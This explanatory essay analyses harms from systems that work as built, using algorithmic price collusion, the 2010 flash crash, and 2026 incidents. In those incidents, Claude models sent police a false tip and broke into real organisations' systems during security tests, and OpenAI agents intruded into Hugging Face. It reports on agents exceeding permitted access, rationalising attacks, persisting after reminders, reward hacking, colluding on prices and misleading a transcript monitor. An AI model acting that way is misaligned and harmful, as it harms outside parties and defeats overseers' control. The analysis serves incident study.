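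But programs trained against one partner collude less when first matched with another. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their programs, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. It rose again as the programs adapted, which took less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did not let their programs learn after the rematch, and the excess of prices over the competitive level fell by 80%. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work in which competition replaced collusion when programs experimented more with low prices.

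One reply to the objection about speed is that Q-learning is unusually slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested more advanced algorithms that use what they learn about one price to judge similar prices. In some runs, these algorithms learned to collude much faster.

Language models do not need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into a market like that of Calvano and colleagues for 300 rounds. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or retaliation. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn.

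Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. The increase was larger when the instructions repeated the importance of profit than when they pointed out that lowering a price usually increases the number of units sold. Agents told repeatedly about profit also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether what an agent wrote affected its prices, the researchers replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. The main result still held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

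A merchant could cause this kind of harm without meaning to. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not. Separately, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical but later rationalised it in a business evaluation.

The objection about matched programs is stronger. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise long-term profit.

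| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one based on a larger model | 21% |

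Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. The evidence on mixed algorithms is less consistent. Fish and colleagues found high prices even when firms used different kinds of pricing agents, and *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* argues that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion.

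Whether pricing agents keep prices high also depends on how a firm connects them to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market for identical products in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Agents kept prices high when they set a price each round after seeing the full price history. They moved towards competitive prices when they instead received summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 rounds. Most of the standard learning algorithms they tested also ended up at competitive prices. In these simulations, therefore, pricing programs can collude, but a particular combination of them may not.

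### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations might adopt software because their local market is changing, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to estimate the software's effect.

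A station's margin is the difference between its price and its costs. Margins did not increase at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins increased only if both adopted it. Assad's earlier working paper estimated that increase at 28%. If the software had simply predicted demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that margins rose because competition weakened.

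The study of fuel stations does not show that the pricing programs learned to collude by themselves. Many stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems (Harrington, 2024). The design of that shared software could have raised prices without rivals' programs learning from each other. The researchers also had to infer which stations used the software, and they could not inspect its code.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

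Trading programs can do harm much faster. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) quotes the report's account of how the selling began.

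Investors were already nervous that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 pm, a large investment firm, which the media named as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its existing shares against a fall. E-Minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The firm's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the firm had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

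High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. As a group, they rarely held more than three or four thousand at once, so they soon began to sell too. Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 in total. Much of the volume came from contracts changing hands repeatedly, but the selling program responded to it by selling faster.

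A simplified model shows how this loop can run away. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within a minute. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, it will sell

0.09 × (10,000 + *mS*)

in the next. If *m* is 1, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If *m* is 6, they settle at about 1,960. Once *m* exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, they never settle and keep growing until the order runs out or something interrupts trading.

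The fall spread to shares because some traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares. According to the regulators, the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 pm. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. Many automated traders stopped buying when prices moved so abruptly, and some shares briefly sold for a cent. By 3 pm, most shares were back at more normal prices.

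### Disputes over the cause

The regulators' report describes the scarcity of buyers and the reactions of other traders as well as the selling program, though it is often read as blaming the program. CFTC Commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, concluded that there was "no one culprit". CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, objected that the firm's orders made up only 1.3% of that day's volume in the contract, and that more than half of its selling came after prices had begun to recover.

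In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-Mini market on several days, including the day of the May 2010 flash crash. Sarao had placed large sell orders and cancelled them before anyone could accept them, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but his guilty plea does not establish how much of the crash he caused.

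The selling program functioned as built under the replacement test, because a faultless copy would have followed the same volume rule. The same applies to programs that sold to limit their holdings or stopped trading when prices became erratic. Sarao broke the law, which complicates the case, but the loop between the programs did not depend on any of them malfunctioning.

### Why each firm may find nothing wrong

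The seller could have found part of the danger by analysing its own program. One unsafe control action is of the "given" type:

*The selling program increases its orders when trading volume is high but few buyers remain.*

A price limit or a minimum selling time would have reduced this risk. But the seller could not have predicted how far prices might fall without knowing how other firms' programs would respond. Those firms had good reasons to limit their holdings and to stop trading in a confused market. Their precautions protected each firm but removed buyers when they were needed, much as Waymo's cautious rule protected individual cars but blocked streets.

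Pricing programs are even harder to analyse from inside one firm. High prices hurt customers but not the seller, so a firm that lists only its own losses will miss this harm. Testing the program alone may not reveal it either. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran their trained programs against nine scripted competitors and found that prices exceeded the competitive level by only 16% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Against the programs' training partners, the figure was 67%. A firm that used such a test would see fairly competitive prices and might reasonably approve the program.

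A better test would be to run the competitors' real programs together, but a firm normally has no access to its rivals' software, and asking for it may create legal risk. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice not to disclose information about pricing algorithms publicly, because regulators could interpret disclosure as communication with competitors. STPA's control structure can include controllers with different owners, but whoever draws it has to know enough about all of them.

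### Circuit breakers

An exchange or a regulator can act on the whole market without knowing how each program works. At 2:45:28 pm during the flash crash, an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. The pause broke the loop because programs that respond to trading volume had no new volume to respond to.

Shares had weaker protection. The market-wide circuit breakers of the time, which halted trading after very large falls, did not trigger. Because of the regulators' findings, the SEC had to devise ways to counter extreme price movements, according to the SEC Historical Society. It had already approved five-minute pauses in June 2010 for individual shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. Later rules prevent trades outside a moving price band. They also halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P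 500 falls by 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20% at any time.

A circuit breaker, which automatically pauses trading, can cause problems when it stops only one part of a connected market. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 of these pauses interrupted trading in shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. When traders could not buy or sell some of the shares, they found it harder to price the funds that held them. Exchanges therefore have to coordinate their pauses as well as set the right limits for triggering them.

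### Competition law

Nothing comparable exists for high prices, which can rise gradually and look like the result of higher costs. Competition law also mainly prohibits agreements between firms, and programs that reach high prices by reacting to each other have made no agreement. Courts have generally tolerated tacit collusion, partly because people find it hard to sustain.

Authorities have more grounds to act when competitors share data or a supplier. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted information-sharing. Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to data weakened collusion, which they see as support for this approach. They also suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a deal would make firms' pricing objectives more alike.

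Firms can't expect to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a firm can understand its own program well and still not know how that program will behave alongside a rival's.

Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can demand firms' pricing programs and test them in a copy of the market, which they could never do with human managers. The later experiments suggest that testers would need to run the programs together, after the same period of learning, and give each the data and settings its owner uses. Bichler and colleagues warn that checking only the prompt and the underlying model is not enough.

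## Agents that did their task and harmed outsiders in 2026

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks through tools such as a web browser. An agent can harm other people while doing its task, as the selling program did in the flash crash. In several incidents in 2026, agents harmed people who had no connection with the task and did not know an agent was involved.

### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

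At about 11:30 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was about a murder and had a form for tips.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website did not describe a suspect.

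Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or use accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. But the company later acknowledged that its list "did not rule out form submissions".

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law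 enforcement.

A spam filter caught the tip and no detective acted on it, so it did little direct harm. If it had got through, it could have wasted investigators' time or drawn their attention to an innocent person.

### Why the prohibitions missed it

In STPA terms, the hazard is that the police hold invented evidence about a real crime. The unsafe control action is of the "given" type:

*Claude submits invented information through a form when the organisation receiving it may treat it as true.*

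Submitting a form is usually harmless, so the context matters. The search box on a library's website is a form, and a ban on all forms would have ruled out many ordinary tasks. Anthropic's list mostly named kinds of action, such as buying something or logging in. Only the ban on destructive submissions referred to an effect, and it is debatable whether a false tip counts as destructive.

A constraint based on the hazard would cover the case more directly:

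*During a test, the model must not send a real organisation anything that it could mistake for a genuine message.*

Engineers could meet this constraint by using copies of web pages, or by blocking each submission and recording what the model would have sent.

Choosing pages at random also made the gap hard to notice in a short trial. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one page in 10,000 has a form through which a false entry could do serious harm. The probability that a test of *n* pages never reaches one is

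(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

The chance of not reaching such a page is about 90% for 1,000 pages, 37% for 10,000 and less than 1% for 50,000. A small trial would therefore probably go well even if a large test would almost certainly reach one.

The tip was in Anthropic's logs from the start, but nobody acted on it for more than two months. The police might have raised the alarm sooner, but the spam filter that protected the detectives also kept them from learning about the problem.

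The case probably passes the replacement test, because another copy of the model would have had the same incomplete instructions. But a single tip doesn't show how often Haiku 4.5 would invent a witness statement when it finds such a form.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and other incidents. In some of the others, Claude got around restrictions to reach data on outside websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and has notified the agencies.

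Anthropic attributes most of these incidents to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip does not fit this description well, because no restriction was blocking the model. The company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

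### Security tests with an open internet connection

Claude did more serious harm in tests of its hacking ability, which Anthropic uses to find out how dangerous a model could be before releasing it. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag, from a target computer.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three exercises in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the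 safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July while reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

| Model | How its reasoning described the outside systems | What it did | How the run ended |
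|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another attack |
| Internal research model | Parts of a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs, of which this is the most aggressive) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted a user account | It lost access |
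| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of an outside system and read one person's data | It used up its allowance of text |

In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is again of the "given" type:

*Claude attacks a system when that system belongs to an organisation outside the exercise.*

The models misunderstood their situation, partly because the prompts contained false information, but their errors differed. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 mostly described the real internet as a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, so telling it that the internet was real would not have corrected its main error.

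The test set-up also made it hard for a model to stop. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but another misconfiguration kept the command from working. It tried seven more times before the run ended. This was a safe command that had no effect, one of the causes STPA analysts look for.

The research model's target was also gone, because the test environment had shut it down after 24 hours. When Anthropic replayed the run with an instruction allowing the model to end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering the shutdown. A working way to stop might therefore have prevented at least this attack.

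### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and an alignment failure occurs when the model itself behaves in ways its developers do not want. The company said the models had been told they had no internet access and arguably had reasonable grounds to treat what they found as simulated.

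Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, largely withdrew this explanation. It attributes the incidents to the models' "biased reasoning" (interpreting evidence in ways that justify what they are already doing) and "recklessness" (continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm). The company also acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

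One reason for the change was a test of how Mythos 5 interpreted evidence. Researchers showed individual tool outputs from the incident to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a real or simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real, but in the original run the model clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. For the research model's main period of deliberation, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

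This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies answered a direct question, while the original model often did not address it. The copies also lacked the context of the run, including the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. A reasonable person who trusted that statement would also be slower to conclude that the internet was real.

But an agent should give up such trust after a modest amount of contrary evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 that the environment is simulated, and that each new observation is twice as likely on the real internet. After seven independent observations, the odds are 128 to 99 that the internet is real. After ten, they are about 10 to 1. The observations would be weaker evidence if a good simulation could produce all of them together.

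A different experiment gives stronger evidence of recklessness. Researchers edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the target system was real. The model then noted that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted against the target about 45% of the time, much as before. It abandoned its original route only when researchers added an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of continuations.

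Reminders about the limits of the exercise also quickly lost their effect. The table shows how often Mythos 5 stopped after a reminder to deal only with systems named in its task.

| When the reminder appeared | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
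| No reminder | 0% |

In July, Anthropic suggested that a prompt that clearly stated which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude from accessing the internet at all. The reminder experiment casts some doubt on this for a run of more than 1,800 actions. But a rule may work better if the model reads it before starting than if it is inserted after the model has begun an attack.

Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited continuations and 67% of those with added evidence that the company was real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read information and changed nothing. A direct message from the operator reduced the rate to zero. When researchers asked the model who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had.

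In all the experiments, researchers replayed only part of each run, which weakens the results because harmful actions earlier in the transcript may have encouraged the model to continue. Tools for examining the models' internal activity gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers that evidence inconclusive.

The biased reasoning also made a safeguard less effective. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after a run, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The monitor had relied on the model's incorrect statement that the environment was simulated.

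This behaviour also occurred without a misconfigured connection. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an exercise in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

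The four incidents in Anthropic's own tests fail the replacement test if isolation was part of the environment's specification, because a properly isolated environment would have prevented them. But given their misunderstanding, Anthropic and Irregular may have had different specifications in mind. Either way, the models' behaviour was not a random fault, because Mythos 5 tended to repeat it.

### How newer models behaved

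Anthropic built simulated scenarios to measure how often its models would behave this way. In a capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside organisation's system. Other scenarios involved ordinary programming and data work that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the limits of its environment.

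| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag scenario | Attempt to cross the limits in the other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the comparison, behaved much better than Mythos 5. But in the capture-the-flag scenario they took harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the results do not show steady improvement across generations.

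The percentages are also hard to apply to real use. The program that ran the scenarios tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably increased the rates. In every run with severe harm, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The scenarios therefore can't show what the models would do if their reasoning left no doubt that real people were involved.

Anthropic also tested the models by starting them just before the harmful actions in three of the original transcripts. Mythos 5.1 declined to take the harmful step about 75% to 85% of the time. Opus 5's behavior varied widely across these similar situations. It declined every time in the Mythos 5 transcript, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 transcript, and almost never in the research model's transcript.

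Anthropic did not find a definite cause, but it suspects that the models differed mainly because of reward hacking learned in flawed training tasks. Its usual pre-release tests had not revealed such severe behaviour. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and the company has since added one.

Almost all the evidence about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people explain them. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can interview employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

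### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Anthropic began its review because of an incident at OpenAI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation. According to OpenAI's account, as summarised by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an agent gained full internet access instead of working on its assigned problem. Over five days it broke into several outside computers and Hugging Face, apparently looking for answers to the test.

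In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, a report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) start their account of the incident much earlier. They use OpenAI's own disclosures to trace the 64 days from the first warning to the discovery of the last model still running.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What OpenAI did |
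|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was posting on a message board, and there had been internet access that the rules did not allow | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led staff to an evaluation in which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | Staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5–7 July | Another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system | Made partial fixes on 5 and 6 July, and resumed the evaluation on 7 July |
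| 10–13 July | About 700 of the agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face | The evaluation continued |
| 19–20 July | After a further alert, OpenAI confirmed that its own models were involved | Shut down the research models on 23 July and stopped training and inference on 25 July |
| 29 July | A final model version was still running | The shutdown came to an end |

The decision to resume on 7 July is the hardest to defend, because OpenAI already knew that agents had taken control of one of its systems. The earlier decisions are harder to judge in hindsight. A company that runs many experiments may receive many alerts that lead nowhere, and this list includes only those that preceded a serious incident. OpenAI also acknowledges in its report that it had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work, so staff may have expected unusual activity.

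An STPA diagram would show OpenAI above the agents as a controller that could stop the evaluation. Its unsafe control action is of the "not given" type:

*OpenAI does not stop an evaluation when agents have gone beyond the systems they may use.*

The matching constraint would require OpenAI to stop the evaluation and resume it only after someone confirms that the agents can no longer do this. Warnings arrived at OpenAI more than six weeks before the intrusion, whereas feedback on the police tip arrived too late to affect the decision.

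METR and Redwood Research also published a report on the incident. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the report acknowledged that it did not cover how effective the safeguards were, how far the security breach extended, or how well OpenAI had investigated. It therefore leaves out much of what an investigator would need to judge the company's management.

### Malfunction, misalignment or mismanagement

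People describe incidents like these in three main ways, and each description directs attention to a different remedy.

On the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* attributes the Claude incidents to the models' "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". An AI system wrote this summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as its official view. "Malfunction" describes the open connection better than it describes the models, which were doing the kind of work the exercise had asked for. Engineers who treated the incidents only as a malfunction would close the connection and stop there. That repair would be worthwhile, but it would not have helped the UK AI Security Institute, which had opened the connection on purpose.

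In its September assessment, Anthropic calls the behaviour misalignment, though it still regards the misconfiguration as the immediate cause. Its evidence supports this description, since different models behaved very differently in the same scenario. It suggests better training, along with monitoring for when training is not enough. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has added a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

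Nguyen and colleagues reject words such as "misaligned" and "rogue" for the Hugging Face incident. They argue that an agent's output results from human processes and decisions, and that investigators who start with the model's behaviour risk helping the company build its defence. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. The question has practical consequences because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating.

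The dates support their argument that OpenAI could have acted sooner. Their view is less helpful in explaining why some models cause trouble and others do not, a difference that an investigator who ignored the model would miss. When Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of its production models carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

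Managers also decide how a model is trained. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. The company left these tasks out of the other version, partly because it had weak evidence that they made models lazy. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

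## What the cases share, and whether such harm could become catastrophic

Anthropic's decision to release the more usable version of Mythos 5 looked reasonable to the people who made it, and so did most of the decisions behind the earlier cases. The table compares ten cases, and its column on who could have known relies on hindsight.

| Case | What worked as built | Where the wrong assumption lay | Who could have known | How long the harm went unseen | Replacement test |
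|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash in Tempe | The driving software, including its braking limits | Picture of the world: pedestrians cross at crossings | Uber, which trained operators to expect other pedestrians | No time, though the hazard was older | Mostly passes, but not if the operator counts as a part |
| San Francisco blackout | The cars and the remote staff | Interaction: cars will not all ask for help at once | Waymo | About an hour from the surge in requests to the suspension | Passes |
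| Hospital risk score | The cost predictions | Objective: cost represents need | The manufacturer and the health systems | About four years or more | Passes |
| Coding agents | The training | Objective: passing the tests means solving the problem | Developers who checked the runs | Varies, and reviewers miss some cases | Passes for the training, but agents broke instructions |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | The training | Objective: approval represents users' interests | OpenAI, whose testers had doubts | About three days | Passes for the training, but the model broke the Model Spec |
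| TikTok's feed | The ranking | Objective: watching means wanting | TikTok, which was testing a remedy by 2022 | Years, if the Commission is right | Passes for the ranking, unclear for dispersion |
| Pricing programs | Each firm's program | Interaction: rival programs will compete | Perhaps nobody with access to only one program | Possibly indefinitely | Passes in simulations, unclear for German petrol stations |
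| Flash crash | The selling program and other traders' programs | Interaction: high volume means many buyers | The seller, in part, and the exchanges | Minutes | Passes |
| False police tip | The model and the test program | Prohibitions: the list covers the harmful actions | Anthropic, from its logs | 72 days | Probably passes |
| Claude's security tests | The models' search for the flag | Picture of the world: outside systems are part of the exercise | Anthropic and Irregular | Up to about seven months | Fails if isolation was part of the specification |

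Most of the assumptions that led to harm hold in ordinary conditions. Patients who cost more are usually sicker, and a trader who sees high volume can usually find buyers. Developers could therefore watch a system work well for a long time without learning where its assumption fails.

Harm tended to last longest when the feedback measured the same thing as the objective, as with the hospital score and TikTok's feed. ChatGPT's ratings had the same weakness, but other feedback from users exposed the flattery within days.

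### Who gains from a repair

Some of these harms could be prevented with little more than a corrected rule. Uber removed its one-second delay, and Anthropic could block form submissions during tests. Neither company profited from the harm. The manufacturer of the hospital score also had no obvious reason to want sick Black patients overlooked, and it worked with the researchers on a better target for the score to predict.

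Other harms come from behavior that the system's owner profits from. A feed that holds people's attention can show them more advertisements, and sellers earn more when prices stay high. Finding the hazard does not give these owners a reason to remove it, so regulators, courts or customers have to press them to do so. For feeds, the conflict between profit and safety may be smaller than it looks, since a different ranking may reduce polarization without lowering engagement.

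In the flash crash, no single owner controlled the whole loop. The same is true of pricing programs, and a firm that stops matching its rivals' high prices may also lose profit.

### The objection that harmful systems mostly do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many harmful AI systems do not work. One example is MIDAS, a Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. The paper criticises researchers and policymakers for assuming that AI products do what their sellers advertise. It argues that fears about misspecified objectives and runaway feedback loops assume that the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated objective.

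Their evidence can't show what proportion of harmful systems are broken, because they excluded cases in which the technology worked. They started with a database of over 800 cases and selected 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which technology described as AI or data-driven reportedly caused harm by failing.

They also define failure broadly. Their categories include design failures, such as choosing an unsuitable target to predict, and missing safety features, under which they discuss the Uber crash. They also mention a hospital algorithm, probably the cost-based risk score, that misjudged Black and lower-income patients. Many systems they would call dysfunctional therefore pass the replacement test.

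Their own examples include both failures and systems that functioned as built. Idaho built a formula for limiting disabled people's Medicaid assistance from data so full of errors that the state had to discard two-thirds of the records. Clean data might have produced different limits, so this was at least partly a failure. Amazon's facial recognition product, Rekognition, falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots when the American Civil Liberties Union tested it at its default setting. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter threshold. Another copy with the same default would have produced similar matches, so Rekognition was functioning as built.

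The distinction affects the remedy. Raji and colleagues point out that nobody has to weigh the harms and benefits of a product that doesn't work, and that consumer protection law already covers misleading claims. These points help against a fraud detector that accuses innocent people, but they are less useful against a feed that many people enjoy, or a score that predicts cost as accurately as its developers intended.

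In 2022, they also called it "extremely premature" to worry about people losing control of highly intelligent autonomous agents. The incidents of 2026 weaken that view, because agents broke into real organisations' systems. But a system can be competent at one task and still show poor judgement, as Mythos 5 did.

### What incident data can say about proportions

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The database added 148 more between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). These totals don't show how many of the systems involved were functioning as built.

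The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the same incidents by cause and type of harm. The share it attributes to "lack of capability or robustness" has fallen every year since 2021, while the share involving fraud and manipulation has grown. About half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The falling share does not necessarily mean that fewer systems are breaking, because a share can fall while the number of incidents rises. If, to use invented numbers, weak systems caused 50 of 100 incidents in one year and 60 of 240 in a later year, their share would fall from 50% to 25% even though they caused more incidents.

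The MIT AI Risk Repository also tags 51% of incidents as intentionally caused. Many of these systems probably worked as built, since a faultless copy of a deepfake generator would be just as useful to a fraudster. The replacement test shows only that no broken part caused the harm, so an investigator still has to determine whether it came from deliberate misuse or a designer's mistake.

The remaining incidents are also hard to sort. The AI Incident Database defines unintentional risks as unintended consequences, such as bias that develops because of incomplete training data. This would put the hospital score in the same category as a software bug. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a separate set of labels for technical causes. These labels record "failure causes" such as insufficient training data, which encourages the person classifying an incident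 to find a failure.

A language model assigns the tracker's labels, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. The project has begun comparing the labels with experts' judgements, but the pilot described in its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* used only ten incident reports.

News coverage adds another bias. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the database's incidents come from news reports, which cover only some events. A crash makes the news the day it happens, but prices that stay slightly too high may never be reported. The MIT AI Risk Repository shows no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year.

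More detailed collections have the opposite problem, because their selection rules largely determine the answer. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examines 150 incidents with documented root causes and classifies each by the boundary between components where it began. Some types, such as endless retry loops (6% of incidents), could arise between working parts, while others, such as chains of timeouts (6.7%), may start with a part that stops responding. But it includes only systems with at least two interacting AI components, so it cannot measure how common interaction problems are among all AI incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws 695 incidents from two public databases, but it likewise includes only one kind, failures in how people and agents interact.

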